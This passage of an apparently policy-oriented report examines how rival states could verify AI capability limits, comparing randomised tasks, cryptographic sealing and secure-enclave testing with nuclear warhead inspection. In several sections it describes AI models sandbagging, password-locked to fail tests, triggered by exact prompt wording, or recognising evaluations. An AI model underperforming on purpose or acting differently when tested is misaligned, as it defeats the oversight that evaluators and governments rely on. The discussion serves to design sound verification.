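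These exercises show how hard it is to get matching results even when everybody is trying to. The participants used models that none of them needed to protect, and no government stood to gain from a low score. When the mathematics scores differed, engineers compared code and found the reason. Rivals with a similar gap might suspect each other of cheating and refuse to hand over their logs. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues for caution even among allies, saying that the British and American institutes should deliberately withhold some kinds of information from the rest of the network.

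*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that China is also building its own state-led safety benchmark, so negotiators might start from two different sets of tests. Repeating the 2024 pilot with a Chinese institute would be an easy way to begin, because the model and the questions are already public and a disagreement about school mathematics would be fairly harmless to practise on.

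### Preparing for a known test

NAAIMES warns that models trained on a benchmark's questions, or even just its format, may score higher than they would on unseen questions. The smaller lag of open models on public benchmarks than on private ones fits that pattern. Canada's industry ministry accordingly advises evaluators to be open about their methods but to withhold details that would undermine a test's validity, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

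That evidence mostly concerns developers who want high scores. A host trying to stay under a capability limit wants low scores, so it would train its model to fail the agreed tasks. The password-locked models and the sandbagging model Oak show that a developer can do this.

A protocol that fixes the prompt word for word makes it even easier for the host to hide its model's ability, because the host could train the model to do badly whenever the prompt contains the agreed wording. Since ordinary users would never type that wording, the model would keep its full ability everywhere except in the test. The two sides would therefore have to vary the phrasing and layout of the tasks as well as their content.

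Some models recognise tests without anyone training them to. Testers in the network's third exercise often saw agents realise that they were in a simulation. Baek and colleagues disguised their test environment by hiding local addresses and file paths, but some agents noticed anyway. Neither exercise measured how much this changed the scores, which it could raise or lower. Seah and colleagues worry that an attacker could persuade an agent to do something harmful by convincing it that nothing was real. NAAIMES adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its reasoning isn't a reliable way to check whether it has.

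### Measuring missiles with agreed equipment

A fixed procedure can work well when the host can't do much to prepare for it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The two missiles had a similar-looking stage, and American inspectors couldn't tell from the outside whether an SS-25 launch canister held an SS-20 instead. The two governments therefore agreed on a neutron detector and a procedure for using it. Inspectors took readings outside the canister, where three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The Soviet side could examine the equipment first, and a neutron count revealed much less about a warhead's design than more detailed radiation measurements would have.

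Soviet officers knew in advance what the inspectors would measure, but this was of limited use. They might have tried to shield the warheads, but they couldn't make them emit fewer neutrons. A model's owner who knows the test tasks in advance, however, can train the model to fail them.

The Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights is a closer guide in this respect. It fixed the sensors in advance, as Bucknall and colleagues note, but it let the visiting country choose the route and wait until about a day before take-off to reveal it. A similar arrangement for AI would fix the testing software and the subject, but keep the tasks secret until shortly before the test.

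### Drawing tasks at random

The simplest way to keep the tasks unpredictable is to agree on a large family of tasks and draw a few at random on the day of the test. In a hypothetical case, the limit is a 30% success rate, and the host's model can complete 60% of hacking tasks of a certain kind. If the protocol lists twenty of these tasks, the host can train the model to score zero on them.

Now suppose that the two sides agree on a family of 1,000 tasks and draw twenty. The host has had time to train the model to fail 200 of the 1,000. On average, only four of the twenty will be tasks it prepared for, and the expected score falls from 60% to 48%, which is still well over the limit. If *s* is the model's true success rate and *f* is the share of the family that the host has prepared for, the expected score is

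*s*(1 − *f*).

To bring the expected score down to 30%, the host would have to prepare for 500 tasks, half the family, instead of twenty. The host could also get lucky, since a model with an expected score of 48% will score 30% or less on twenty tasks about 8% of the time. On a hundred tasks, this would happen less than once in a thousand tests.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that training a model to fail one task doesn't make it fail others. Oak had learned to underperform on capture-the-flag exercises in general, so it would probably have done badly on any selection of them. Random draws work against a host that has trained its model to fail particular tasks, but do little against one that has trained it to be bad at hacking in general. Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task is still the best remedy for that. Making the family of tasks more varied would help a bit,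 but it would also give the two sides more to argue about when deciding which tasks to include.

### Sealing the tests beforehand

The inspector might prefer not to show the host 1,000 tasks at all. It could keep a test secret and still prove later that the test hadn't changed by using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Anyone who has the file can recompute the fingerprint, but nobody has a practical way to find a different file with the same fingerprint. The inspector adds random characters to the file, so that the host can't identify its contents by guessing, and gives the host the fingerprint weeks before the test. On the day of the test, the inspector reveals the file and the host checks that the fingerprint matches.

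This proves that the inspector didn't rewrite the test after seeing how the model behaved. It doesn't prove that the test is fair or even on the agreed subject. It also works only once, because a host that has seen the test can train the next model on it. (Secure hardware might let a model take a test that its owner never sees.)

The two methods work better together. The inspector could write 1,000 tasks and give the host a separate fingerprint for each. The two sides would draw twenty at random, and the inspector would reveal only those, keeping the other 980 for later tests. Seeing the twenty would give the host some idea of what the rest were like. If a tenth of the tasks were outside the agreed subject, a draw of twenty would miss them all about 12% of the time, and a draw of fifty about 0.5%.

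Neither side should control which test tasks are selected. Each could choose a secret number and give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and then both would reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the tasks. The selection would be random if at least one side had chosen its number at random. The host would first have to submit a fingerprint of the model's weights, because otherwise it could retrain the model after seeing which tasks were selected.

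The cryptography is routine, but there seems to be no public example of two governments using it to test a model. It would mainly be useful for settling arguments about who changed what and when, which are probably easier to resolve than arguments about whether a test was hard enough.

### A fixed core and a short adaptive phase

Choosing tasks at random still leaves out methods that nobody thought of beforehand. To allow for these, the two sides could start with a fixed core of tests and then give the inspector, say, five days to adapt its methods. They would agree on the subject and a maximum number of queries. At the end, the inspector would have to choose one method and run it on tasks it hadn't used before.

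NAAIMES recommends much the same division for ordinary testing. Testers would experiment by hand on two to five tasks, refine their method on perhaps 70–80% of the rest, and keep the remaining tasks for the final score. It calls tuning a method on the tasks used for the final score one of the most common and most serious mistakes in elicitation.

In a test between rivals, that mistake could produce a false accusation. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25%, below a limit of 30%, and the inspector tries twenty prompts on the same twenty tasks. Even if all the prompts are equally good, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will score above 30% by luck, assuming the attempts are independent. The best-scoring prompt would have only about a one-in-five chance of exceeding the limit again on twenty fresh tasks, and about a one-in-ten chance on a hundred. The host could repeat this final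 run, even though nobody could repeat the five days of guesswork that produced the prompt.

The adaptive phase would still show the host some of the inspector's methods. The inspector could withhold its best ones, but then it might find little that the core had missed. The host would also want the right to block queries that strayed from the agreed subject, and it could use that right to stop a productive line of questioning. The inspector should therefore record every blocked query, and the model shouldn't be cleared if the host blocks many.

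## What do nuclear warhead inspections teach about testing without disclosure?

An inspector who reads a test's results learns much more than whether the model is over the limit, however the two sides choose the tasks. Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on the similar problem of confirming that a sealed container holds a real warhead without finding out how the warhead works. They have built instruments that take a revealing measurement but display only a yes or a no, and have tried one on a real weapon part. An AI test could hide its results the same way, but it couldn't copy the measurement itself, because a good detector will find plutonium whoever operates it, while a hidden capability may show up only for a skilled tester.

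### Why warheads are hard to inspect

Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count without learning how a warhead works. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) attributes this to secrecy, since limits on the warheads themselves would have required more intrusive inspections than the nuclear states would accept. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore et al., 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to prove to a treaty partner that it has dismantled a warhead.

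A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need proof that each warhead was genuine, because a state could otherwise hand over fakes and keep the real ones. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes two kinds of fake. One has the right shape but a cheaper material, such as plutonium from a civilian reactor. The other has the right material in a shape that wouldn't work as a weapon. An inspector could rule out both by taking the warhead apart, but would then learn its design.

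In 1967, the United States measured the trade-off between reliable inspection and secrecy in an exercise called Field Test 34. Teams of inspectors followed weapons through the stages of destruction and tried to tell real ones from fakes. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, reports that with the least access, many of the teams' verdicts were mostly guesses, and that the inspectors would have needed complete access to be reasonably certain. Yet even the lowest level of access exposed many classified items, and over the whole exercise the inspectors picked up 56% of those they could have seen.

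### Agreed thresholds or a known warhead

Scientists have developed two ways of using instruments to get around the trade-off. In the attribute method, the two sides agree on properties that a warhead should have, set a threshold for each, and check whether the object meets the thresholds. This hides the exact values. An inspector who learns that an object contains more than 500 grams of plutonium can't tell whether it contains 501 grams or five kilograms.

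To avoid disclosure, thresholds have to be loose. The United States has disclosed that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least 500 grams, and that four kilograms is hypothetically enough for a bomb (Yan and Glaser, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*). A lump with an eighth of that amount could therefore pass a 500-gram test. Kane, Lemley and colleagues point out more generally in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (2000) that warhead designs vary so much that any range wide enough to include them all will also include objects that aren't warheads.

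The template method compares an object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The two sides measure the genuine warhead, store the readings as a fingerprint, and check later objects against it. Since the inspector never sees the readings, the two sides don't have to negotiate over secret numbers, and they can demand a very close match. It is hard to get the first genuine warhead, known as the golden warhead. Proposals usually call for picking one at random from a missile on active duty, because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with duds. The fingerprint must then stay secret and unaltered between inspections, and Kane and colleagues suggest storage that needs a key from each side.

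*Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014), presented at a workshop for American and Chinese specialists, reported on trials at Pantex, the plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. The instruments clearly distinguished different types of weapon and component, but identifying an individual weapon was very difficult.

### From detector to answer

Both methods need an information barrier, because the raw readings from a warhead are classified. On 16 August 2000, American scientists demonstrated one to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos National Laboratory, using a real weapon core, or pit. The system used two gamma-ray instruments and a neutron counter to check six attributes. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the scientists showed that the pit had the declared characteristics without releasing classified information.

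| Attribute | Test | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Several characteristic gamma-ray peaks stand out from the background | Gamma rays |
| It is weapons-grade | Plutonium-240 amounts to less than a tenth of the plutonium-239 | Gamma rays |
| There is enough of it | At least 500 grams | Neutrons and gamma rays |
| Its age | Old or new, divided at 1 January 1997 | Gamma rays |
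| It is metal, not oxide | Oxide counts as present only if a neutron measurement and a gamma-ray peak both indicate it | Neutrons and gamma rays |
| It is symmetrical | None of eight banks of detectors differs from the average by more than 15% | Neutrons |

The measurement starts with gamma rays, which each isotope, or variety, of plutonium emits at its own set of energies. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) explain in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* that plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 both have peaks near 640 kiloelectronvolts, so software can calculate the ratio of the two isotopes from those peaks. But gamma rays are a poor guide to mass, because plutonium absorbs so many of its own. At 600 kiloelectronvolts, 2.4 millimetres of the metal stops half of them.

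Neutrons escape more easily. Most come from plutonium-240 atoms that split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so a counter that detects these bursts can be used to estimate the amount of plutonium-240. Dividing that amount by the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 gives the amount of plutonium-239. In a hypothetical object with 60 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06, there would be one kilogram of plutonium-239.

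A computer inside a shielded cabinet compares each result with its threshold. Only the yes or no for each attribute passes through a final barrier to the display. *Information Barriers* (MacArthur, 2000) recommends several moderately strong layers of protection instead of one very strong layer, so that no single failure can release the secrets.

### Who checks the machine?

Both the host and the inspector have to trust the information barrier. The host worries that the inspector has hidden a recorder or transmitter in it, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to display "yes" whatever is in the container. Measures that reassure one side tend to alarm the other, since the host wants the cabinet shut and the inspector wants to look inside.

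The Los Alamos system dealt with this by having two modes. In open mode, used when no secrets were present, visitors could see how the measurements worked. The American team first measured two unclassified samples in open mode: an uneven arrangement of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. It then measured the pit in secure mode. Afterwards the Russians chose the oxide sample to be measured again in secure mode, to check that the results matched. The Americans also showed that the system shut itself down if anybody tried to breach the barrier.

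These checks were sensible, but they couldn't rule out rigging. A cleverly rigged machine would give correct readings for known samples and false ones for the pit, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only when their software detected a test.

Another safeguard is to build several identical machines and take most of them apart. Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspector supplies *n* copies and the host dismantles all but two. If the inspector has rigged two of them, the chance that exactly those two survive is

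2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

or one in 45 with ten copies. (A single rigged copy would survive one time in five. The host would then have to notice that it behaved differently from its honest twin.)

Dismantling a machine helps only if experts can recognise tampering. Modern chips contain millions of parts, many too small to show up in X-ray images. Vavrek and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever prove to both sides' satisfaction that an electronic barrier has no hidden functions. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are bigger and simpler.

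Kowitt and colleagues built a computer-free barrier from about 500 ordinary electrical components, each large enough to test or X-ray individually. Only 15 carry the detector's raw signal. The apparatus fires neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within two agreed time intervals. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at the energy corresponding to one interval but not the other, so the ratio of the two counts shows how much uranium-235 the neutrons passed through. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in a billion trials.

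This experiment is the most convincing recent answer to the trust problem, but it was done in a laboratory on thin pieces of uranium. The team hasn't yet tested plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. It also based its main result on the two days when the neutron source was stable.

### What governments and scientists have tried

The most famous measurement of a rival's warhead used no barrier. In July 1989 the Soviet Union invited American scientists aboard the *Slava*, a cruiser in the Black Sea, to show that inspectors could detect nuclear warheads on cruise missiles at sea. The Americans came as private citizens through the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Their government discouraged the trip because it didn't want the Soviets to ask to visit an American ship in return.

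Cliff and colleagues recount that the Americans placed their own detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a warhead for around 20 minutes. They recorded the full range of gamma rays, which showed both plutonium-239 and highly enriched uranium. In a separate test, Soviet helicopters flew past at 30 and 80 metres and detected neutrons from the warhead, but their equipment couldn't identify its type.

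Accounts differ on how much the visitors learned. According to Cliff and colleagues, most analysts think the single gamma-ray reading revealed no sensitive design information. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) describes the publications that followed the experiment as probably the most precise public source on the construction of a real nuclear weapon. These views may be compatible, since the publications included theoretical models of warheads as well as the reading. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, suggested that the team took only one reading because a series from different distances could have revealed the warhead's internal layout.

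The two governments did not follow up on the experiment, and they left these missiles out of their main treaty. Their next serious attempt was the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002 and also involved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. It was meant to let the IAEA monitor plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, including plutonium still in the shape of weapon parts.

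*The Trilateral Initiative*, by Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes four levels of ambition that the three parties considered. They settled on the second, accepting secret objects without trying to prove that they came from warheads. Inspectors would check just three attributes from behind an information barrier: the presence of plutonium, a weapons-grade mix of isotopes and a minimum mass. The scientists cooperated closely. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), a paper on the measuring system, has authors from American laboratories, Russian institutes and the IAEA.

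By November 2001 the two governments were close to settling a model inspection agreement, but neither ever put it into use. New administrations in Washington and Moscow had less interest in the project and chose, as Shea puts it, to "call it a success, and walk away". The two sides also disagreed about what to submit. The Americans wanted to submit whole pits, while the Russians wanted to melt pits down into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate and didn't get it.

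The working group reported that no technical problem stood in the way. That was a little optimistic, because the parties hadn't settled how inspectors could be sure of the equipment or what would happen if an object failed. One option was for the IAEA to build the equipment and the states to review it, which might have taken 18 months. The group preferred to have the states build several copies and let the IAEA take one away to examine. Politics ended the project before anyone found out whether either government would have trusted the results.

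Work on the technology continued after the Trilateral Initiative ended. Russian scientists finished their version of the measuring system and demonstrated it to a joint audience at Sarov in 2009. Yan and Glaser report that China completed its own system in 2011, which measures six plutonium attributes like those used at Los Alamos. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for a real one.

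### Comparing two objects without recording their secrets

A barrier that holds secret data can leak, so some physicists have tried to avoid collecting the data. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The physical versions show that two objects are the same.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues at Princeton used tubes of gel in which passing neutrons create bubbles (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes the tubes to a pattern of neutrons that is the exact opposite of the warhead's shadow. The inspector then puts an object between the tubes and a neutron source. If the object matches the reference warhead, the shadow and its opposite add up to the same number of bubbles in every tube, apart from random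 variation. The inspector could have predicted that result without an inspection, so it reveals nothing about the design. If the object is a fake, the bubble counts differ between tubes by more than random variation would explain.

The team used aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads, and aimed for about 1,191 bubbles per tube. The genuine arrangement gave a flat result across the tubes. Reversing the cubes, adding a steel cube or removing one produced unmistakable differences. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine object would deviate at least that much by chance about 1.3% of the time, so inspectors would want to repeat the test.

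The host could still cheat by preparing the tubes to match a fake, so the inspector decides at random which tubes go with which object. Suppose there is one reference warhead and the host submits nine fakes, with nine sets of tubes to match them and one honest set. The host escapes detection if the honest set happens to go to the reference warhead, a one-in-ten chance. If each test also has a 10% chance of missing a mismatch, the host's chance of success is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Repeating the test lowers that chance.

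At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Vavrek and colleagues sent X-rays through an object and then into a metal foil whose thickness only the host knew. Each isotope in the object removes X-rays of particular energies, which changes the glow from the foil. The inspector can compare the glow for two objects but can't work out what is in either without knowing the foil. They used depleted uranium as a stand-in for a warhead and lead for the fakes. Complete fakes differed from the original by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations and a half-fake by 4.6, while the genuine object differed by only 1.7 when they measured it again the next day. The method isn't strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the disguised readings and might extract something from them. Extra plates of unknown thickness would make that harder.

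Both methods give the host a good deal of control over the equipment. Sandia National Laboratories tried to return some of that control to the inspector with a device called CONFIDANTE, which it described in R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017). Two objects sit on opposite sides of a neutron detector, and a patterned cylinder rotates around the detector. One half of the pattern is the reverse of the other. If the objects are identical, their signals cancel out and the count stays steady, so the inspector can watch it live. In tests, the count stayed steady with identical plutonium oxide hemispheres and varied with two different objects. But if the objects are slightly misaligned, the readings can reveal their outlines.

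All three experiments worked, but none used a warhead, and they prove only that two objects match. Brubaker (2019), in *Warhead confirmation techniques and considerations*, points out that both template and zero-knowledge methods need one known warhead to start with.

### What an AI test could borrow

An information barrier for AI would keep the model's attempts and its score inside a sealed system, and the inspector would learn only whether the score was over the limit. The host wouldn't have to reveal how its model breaks into networks or which inputs make it misbehave. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control, the host could then safely allow a deeper test. The barrier might also protect the inspector, if it could hide the tasks and fine-tuning data from the host.

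Thresholds would cause less trouble for AI models than for warheads. A warhead's mass threshold has to be loose because the real mass is secret, but an AI red line is a number both sides have already agreed on. If the limit for hacking were 30%, the barrier could test for that exact figure.

The practice of measuring known samples would carry over too. Before and after testing the secret model, the two sides could run two open models through the same system, one known to be over the limit and one known to be under it. If the answers were wrong, they would know that something was broken or rigged. Correct answers would be reassuring but not conclusive, as with the plutonium oxide at Los Alamos.

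### Where the comparison breaks down

The amount of plutonium in a warhead doesn't depend on who measures it. Heavy shielding or a poor detector can spoil the reading, but better equipment brings it closer to the true value. A model's score depends on the tester, and nobody knows its true maximum. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar contrast, arguing that trained experts can check nuclear measurements against objective standards and that AI has nothing equivalent. The claim about AI is slightly too strong, because a program can check objectively whether a model has copied a file from a locked server, but no such standard exists for deciding whether a model that failed could have succeeded.

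An information barrier does not fix under-elicitation and could make it worse by hiding the failed attempts that adaptive testers learn from. Software inside the barrier might do some of the adapting, but the inspector would have to trust that it adapted well without seeing what it had tried. For human testers, a barrier suits the fixed part of a test much better than the adaptive part.

The host's incentives are also opposite in the two cases. A state dismantling a warhead wants credit for a real one, so it wants the detector to find plutonium. Göttsche and Kirchner observe that if shielding made the result inconclusive, the host would have good reason to declare the shielding or offer another method. A state whose AI model is being tested usually wants the test to find nothing. It is more like a country with an undeclared warhead, which the instruments at Los Alamos were not designed to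 search for.

The template method transfers to AI only for identifying a model. Inspectors can identify an AI model far more precisely than a warhead, because a digital fingerprint distinguishes any two versions of a file, whereas the Pantex instruments could barely distinguish two weapons of the same type. But a fingerprint can't show that a new model is dangerous. Rival states have not agreed on a reference model for dangerous capability, and one would be of limited use because a second dangerous model could have entirely different weights.

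The two sides could instead test whether the secret model outperforms a particular open model on the same tasks with the same methods. The open model would give them a shared baseline, so they would have no secret golden copy to guard. The comparison would still understate the secret model's capability if the host had trained it to underperform.

### How yes-or-no answers add up

A single yes or no about whether a model's score exceeds a threshold reveals very little, but an inspector who can move the threshold and ask again can soon work out the score. Suppose the hidden score is 37 out of 100. The inspector first asks whether it is above 50, then halves the remaining range with each question.

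| Question | Is the score above... | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50? | No | 0 to 50 |
| 2 | 25? | Yes | 25 to 50 |
| 3 | 37.5? | No | 25 to 37.5 |
| 4 | 31.3? | Yes | 31.3 to 37.5 |
| 5 | 34.4? | Yes | 34.4 to 37.5 |
| 6 | 35.9? | Yes | 35.9 to 37.5 |
| 7 | 36.7? | Yes | 36.7 to 37.5 |

After *k* questions, the range is 100/2ᵏ points wide. Seven questions narrow it to about 0.8 of a point, so the answers reveal almost everything the barrier was supposed to hide.

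An agreement should fix the threshold, as Kowitt and colleagues would fix their time intervals and statistical tests, and it should also limit the number of tests of each model. Even with a fixed threshold, an inspector who can repeat the test on fresh tasks can learn a lot. Suppose the threshold is 30% and each test uses twenty tasks. A model with a true success rate of 25% will exceed the threshold by luck in about 21 tests out of a hundred, and a model with a rate of 15% in only about two. By counting these false alarms, the inspector can estimate how close the model's true rate is to the threshold.

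Nuclear physicists have run into the same problem. One of MIT's methods gives the inspector a single number per measurement, and one number is too little to reconstruct a warhead's shape. But Fichtlscherer and colleagues simulated 1,030 such measurements from different positions, with 1% random error, and reconstructed a three-layered ball from them. They made the task easier by assuming that the object was perfectly symmetrical and that they knew where its centre was. Even so, their result is a reason not to consider a measurement method safe just because each answer is short.

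The subject of the questions matters as well as their number. From a score of 37, a rival would learn roughly how good the model is at hacking in general, but separate answers about seven kinds of network would show which ones the model can enter. The barrier should therefore give one answer for a whole batch of tasks, and the inspector shouldn't be able to choose batches that isolate a single skill.

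Enforcing these limits also requires a machine that both sides trust. Warhead inspectors can keep theirs simple, because counting neutrons takes only a few hundred parts. A leading AI model needs advanced chips with billions of transistors, the kind of hardware that nuclear scientists have spent 25 years trying to keep out of their barriers.

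## Can secure hardware let a rival test a model it cannot see?

The chips that run leading models can already hide data from whoever operates them, using a feature called a secure enclave. In August 2026 Google let outsiders question one of its models inside an enclave, where they couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. This is an advance for tests between companies, and perhaps between allies. It falls well short of what rival states need, because neither of the two main public pilots included fine-tuning, and a state that controls the building can attack the chips in ways their makers never claimed to prevent.

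### Inside the enclave

As Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals*, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory, and the chip uses them to sign statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone reading the memory from outside should see only gibberish. The chip destroys the key when the enclave shuts down.

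A test of the imaginary hacking model would go like this:

1. One side supplies the machine and starts an enclave with software that both sides have agreed on. Its only special privilege is that it can switch the enclave off.
2. Each side sends the chip a random number and gets back an attestation, a signed list of fingerprints of the software in the enclave. The random number shows that the statement is new. Each side compares the fingerprints with those it has worked out from the published source code.
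3. The host submits the program that runs its model, and the inspector submits the program that sets the tasks and scores the answers. Each side approves the other's program.
4. The host sends its weights and the inspector sends its tasks, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The enclave runs the approved programs, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The result can be as short as a yes or no, like the output of a nuclear information barrier. Neither side has to trust the other to delete its secrets, because both have already checked the software that deletes them.

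Approving programs is hard because they can contain secrets too. The host's program may reveal how its model works, and the inspector's may reveal how it tests. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive lines. The enclave then checks that the hidden lines use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This assures a reader that the hidden code isn't copying the test questions to somebody else, even though the reader can't see what the code does.

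Neither side can inspect the lowest layers of software, which come with the processor, so both have to trust the manufacturer.

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A host could pass the test by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. To prevent this, the enclave's signed statement can include a fingerprint of the weights and the program that runs them. If the host must also run its everyday model in enclaves, those can sign the same kind of statement, and a mismatch would reveal the substitution. Scher and Thiergart would also check where the weights came from, by rerunning part of the training to see whether it produces the declared weights.

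The inspector wouldn't have to check every server. Suppose, for illustration, that a host secretly runs a stronger model on 5% of its declared servers. If the inspector demands signed fingerprints from fifty servers chosen at random, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will be running the stronger model.

*Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes that an enclave run the audit and publish the signed result in a public registry, so that users can check that they are talking to a model that passed. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's nor Amazon's main service for running AI models yet lets customers check that a model is running in an enclave, although both companies sell enclaves for other work.

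Updates complicate verification because changing a single weight changes the model's fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of every change, which could show that a new version differs only slightly from the one the inspector tested. But even a small change may be unsafe. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning restored most of a small model's deleted knowledge, so an agreement that allowed minor updates without retesting could allow dangerous ones.

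A stronger model that the host never declared would still go untested. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes attaching monitoring devices to AI chips, acknowledges that these devices provide no information about data centres that don't have them.

A host could also cheat without switching models. It could submit a password-locked model for testing, then use the same model with the password after the inspectors left. Every fingerprint would match. An enclave can prove that the inspectors tested the right model, but finding the model's hidden capabilities takes fine-tuning.

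### Two pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open software for this kind of test, supplied the system for both pilots. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the 2024 pilot, a rehearsal with nothing secret on either side, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Both sides had secrets to protect in the second pilot, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

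| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | The UK institute as tester, Anthropic as model owner | AVERI, a nonprofit, and then Singapore's institute as testers, Google as model owner |
| Model | GPT-2, an old public model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret |
| Questions | Five from a public biology set | Unreleased prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons and from Singapore's institute |
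| Anything beyond queries? | No | No |
| Reported cost | 28 minutes of everyone's time, including 71 seconds of transferring data and running the model | Less than 5% extra computing, a figure from Nvidia that the pilot didn't measure |
| Main limits | The tester could see the model's design | The tester couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services checked the attestation |

In the 2026 pilot, the MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

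This keeps a developer from training on the test questions, which is what the partners wanted. The testers only looked at how the model answered harmful requests, so this isn't worst-case testing. The model was also small enough to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The trust arrangements would suit rivals even less. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the company that operates the computer and the company that made the chip work together against the user. In this pilot, Google operated the computers, owned the model and helped to verify the attestation. Removing all of Google's private code from the program that ran the model would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect. That was reasonable for a tester with no particular reason to suspect Google, but an intelligence service would probably have refused to continue.

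In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement between the American government and OpenMined on ways to test AI when the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement gives the effects of AI on work and productivity as examples of what testers might measure, and does not mention fine-tuning or foreign models.

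### Fine-tuning a model nobody may look at

Fine-tuning in an enclave would follow the same steps, with one more program to approve. The inspector would send in its training examples along with its tasks. The program would adjust a copy of the weights in protected memory and score the retrained model on the tasks. Only the agreed result would leave the enclave, which would then erase the retrained copy.

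Fine-tuning on secure hardware is better for both sides than fine-tuning on the host's ordinary machines. The inspector's training data stays hidden, and the host doesn't keep the improved model. The inspector also gets evidence that the training took place, which is difficult to get from the model's behaviour alone. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that testing a model from outside can't show whether it was fine-tuned as agreed. One earlier method plants a secret trigger in the training data and checks the model for it afterwards, but this catches only a provider that skipped the training completely.

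Every new program the inspector wants to try needs approval, which slows testing. In the 2024 pilot, agreeing on one simple computation took about 27 minutes with all the stakeholders on the same call. At that pace, 200 changes would take about 90 hours, and the pilot involved friendly organisations discussing five public biology questions. A rival's security staff would review each program far more slowly, and could deliberately delay approval.

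The two sides could reduce the number of approvals by agreeing in advance on a flexible program, which might let the inspector choose the prompts, the training examples, the number of training steps and a few other settings without asking again. That would cover much ordinary fine-tuning, but the inspector would still be choosing without seeing the failed attempts. Scher and Thiergart think that enclaves could perhaps handle this kind of test, but that it would be much more complex to specify which code is acceptable and what the evaluators may see.

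Size is a problem as well. In 2024, when Scher and Thiergart wrote, Nvidia's protection worked only for a single chip. It now covers more. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models across eight protected chips in one server. With the right settings, the protection slowed ordinary use by 1–3% and training by about 10–13%. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured losses of 13–27% in ordinary use before they fixed the software. (All four work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and Asad and Grunseid measured speed without testing security.)

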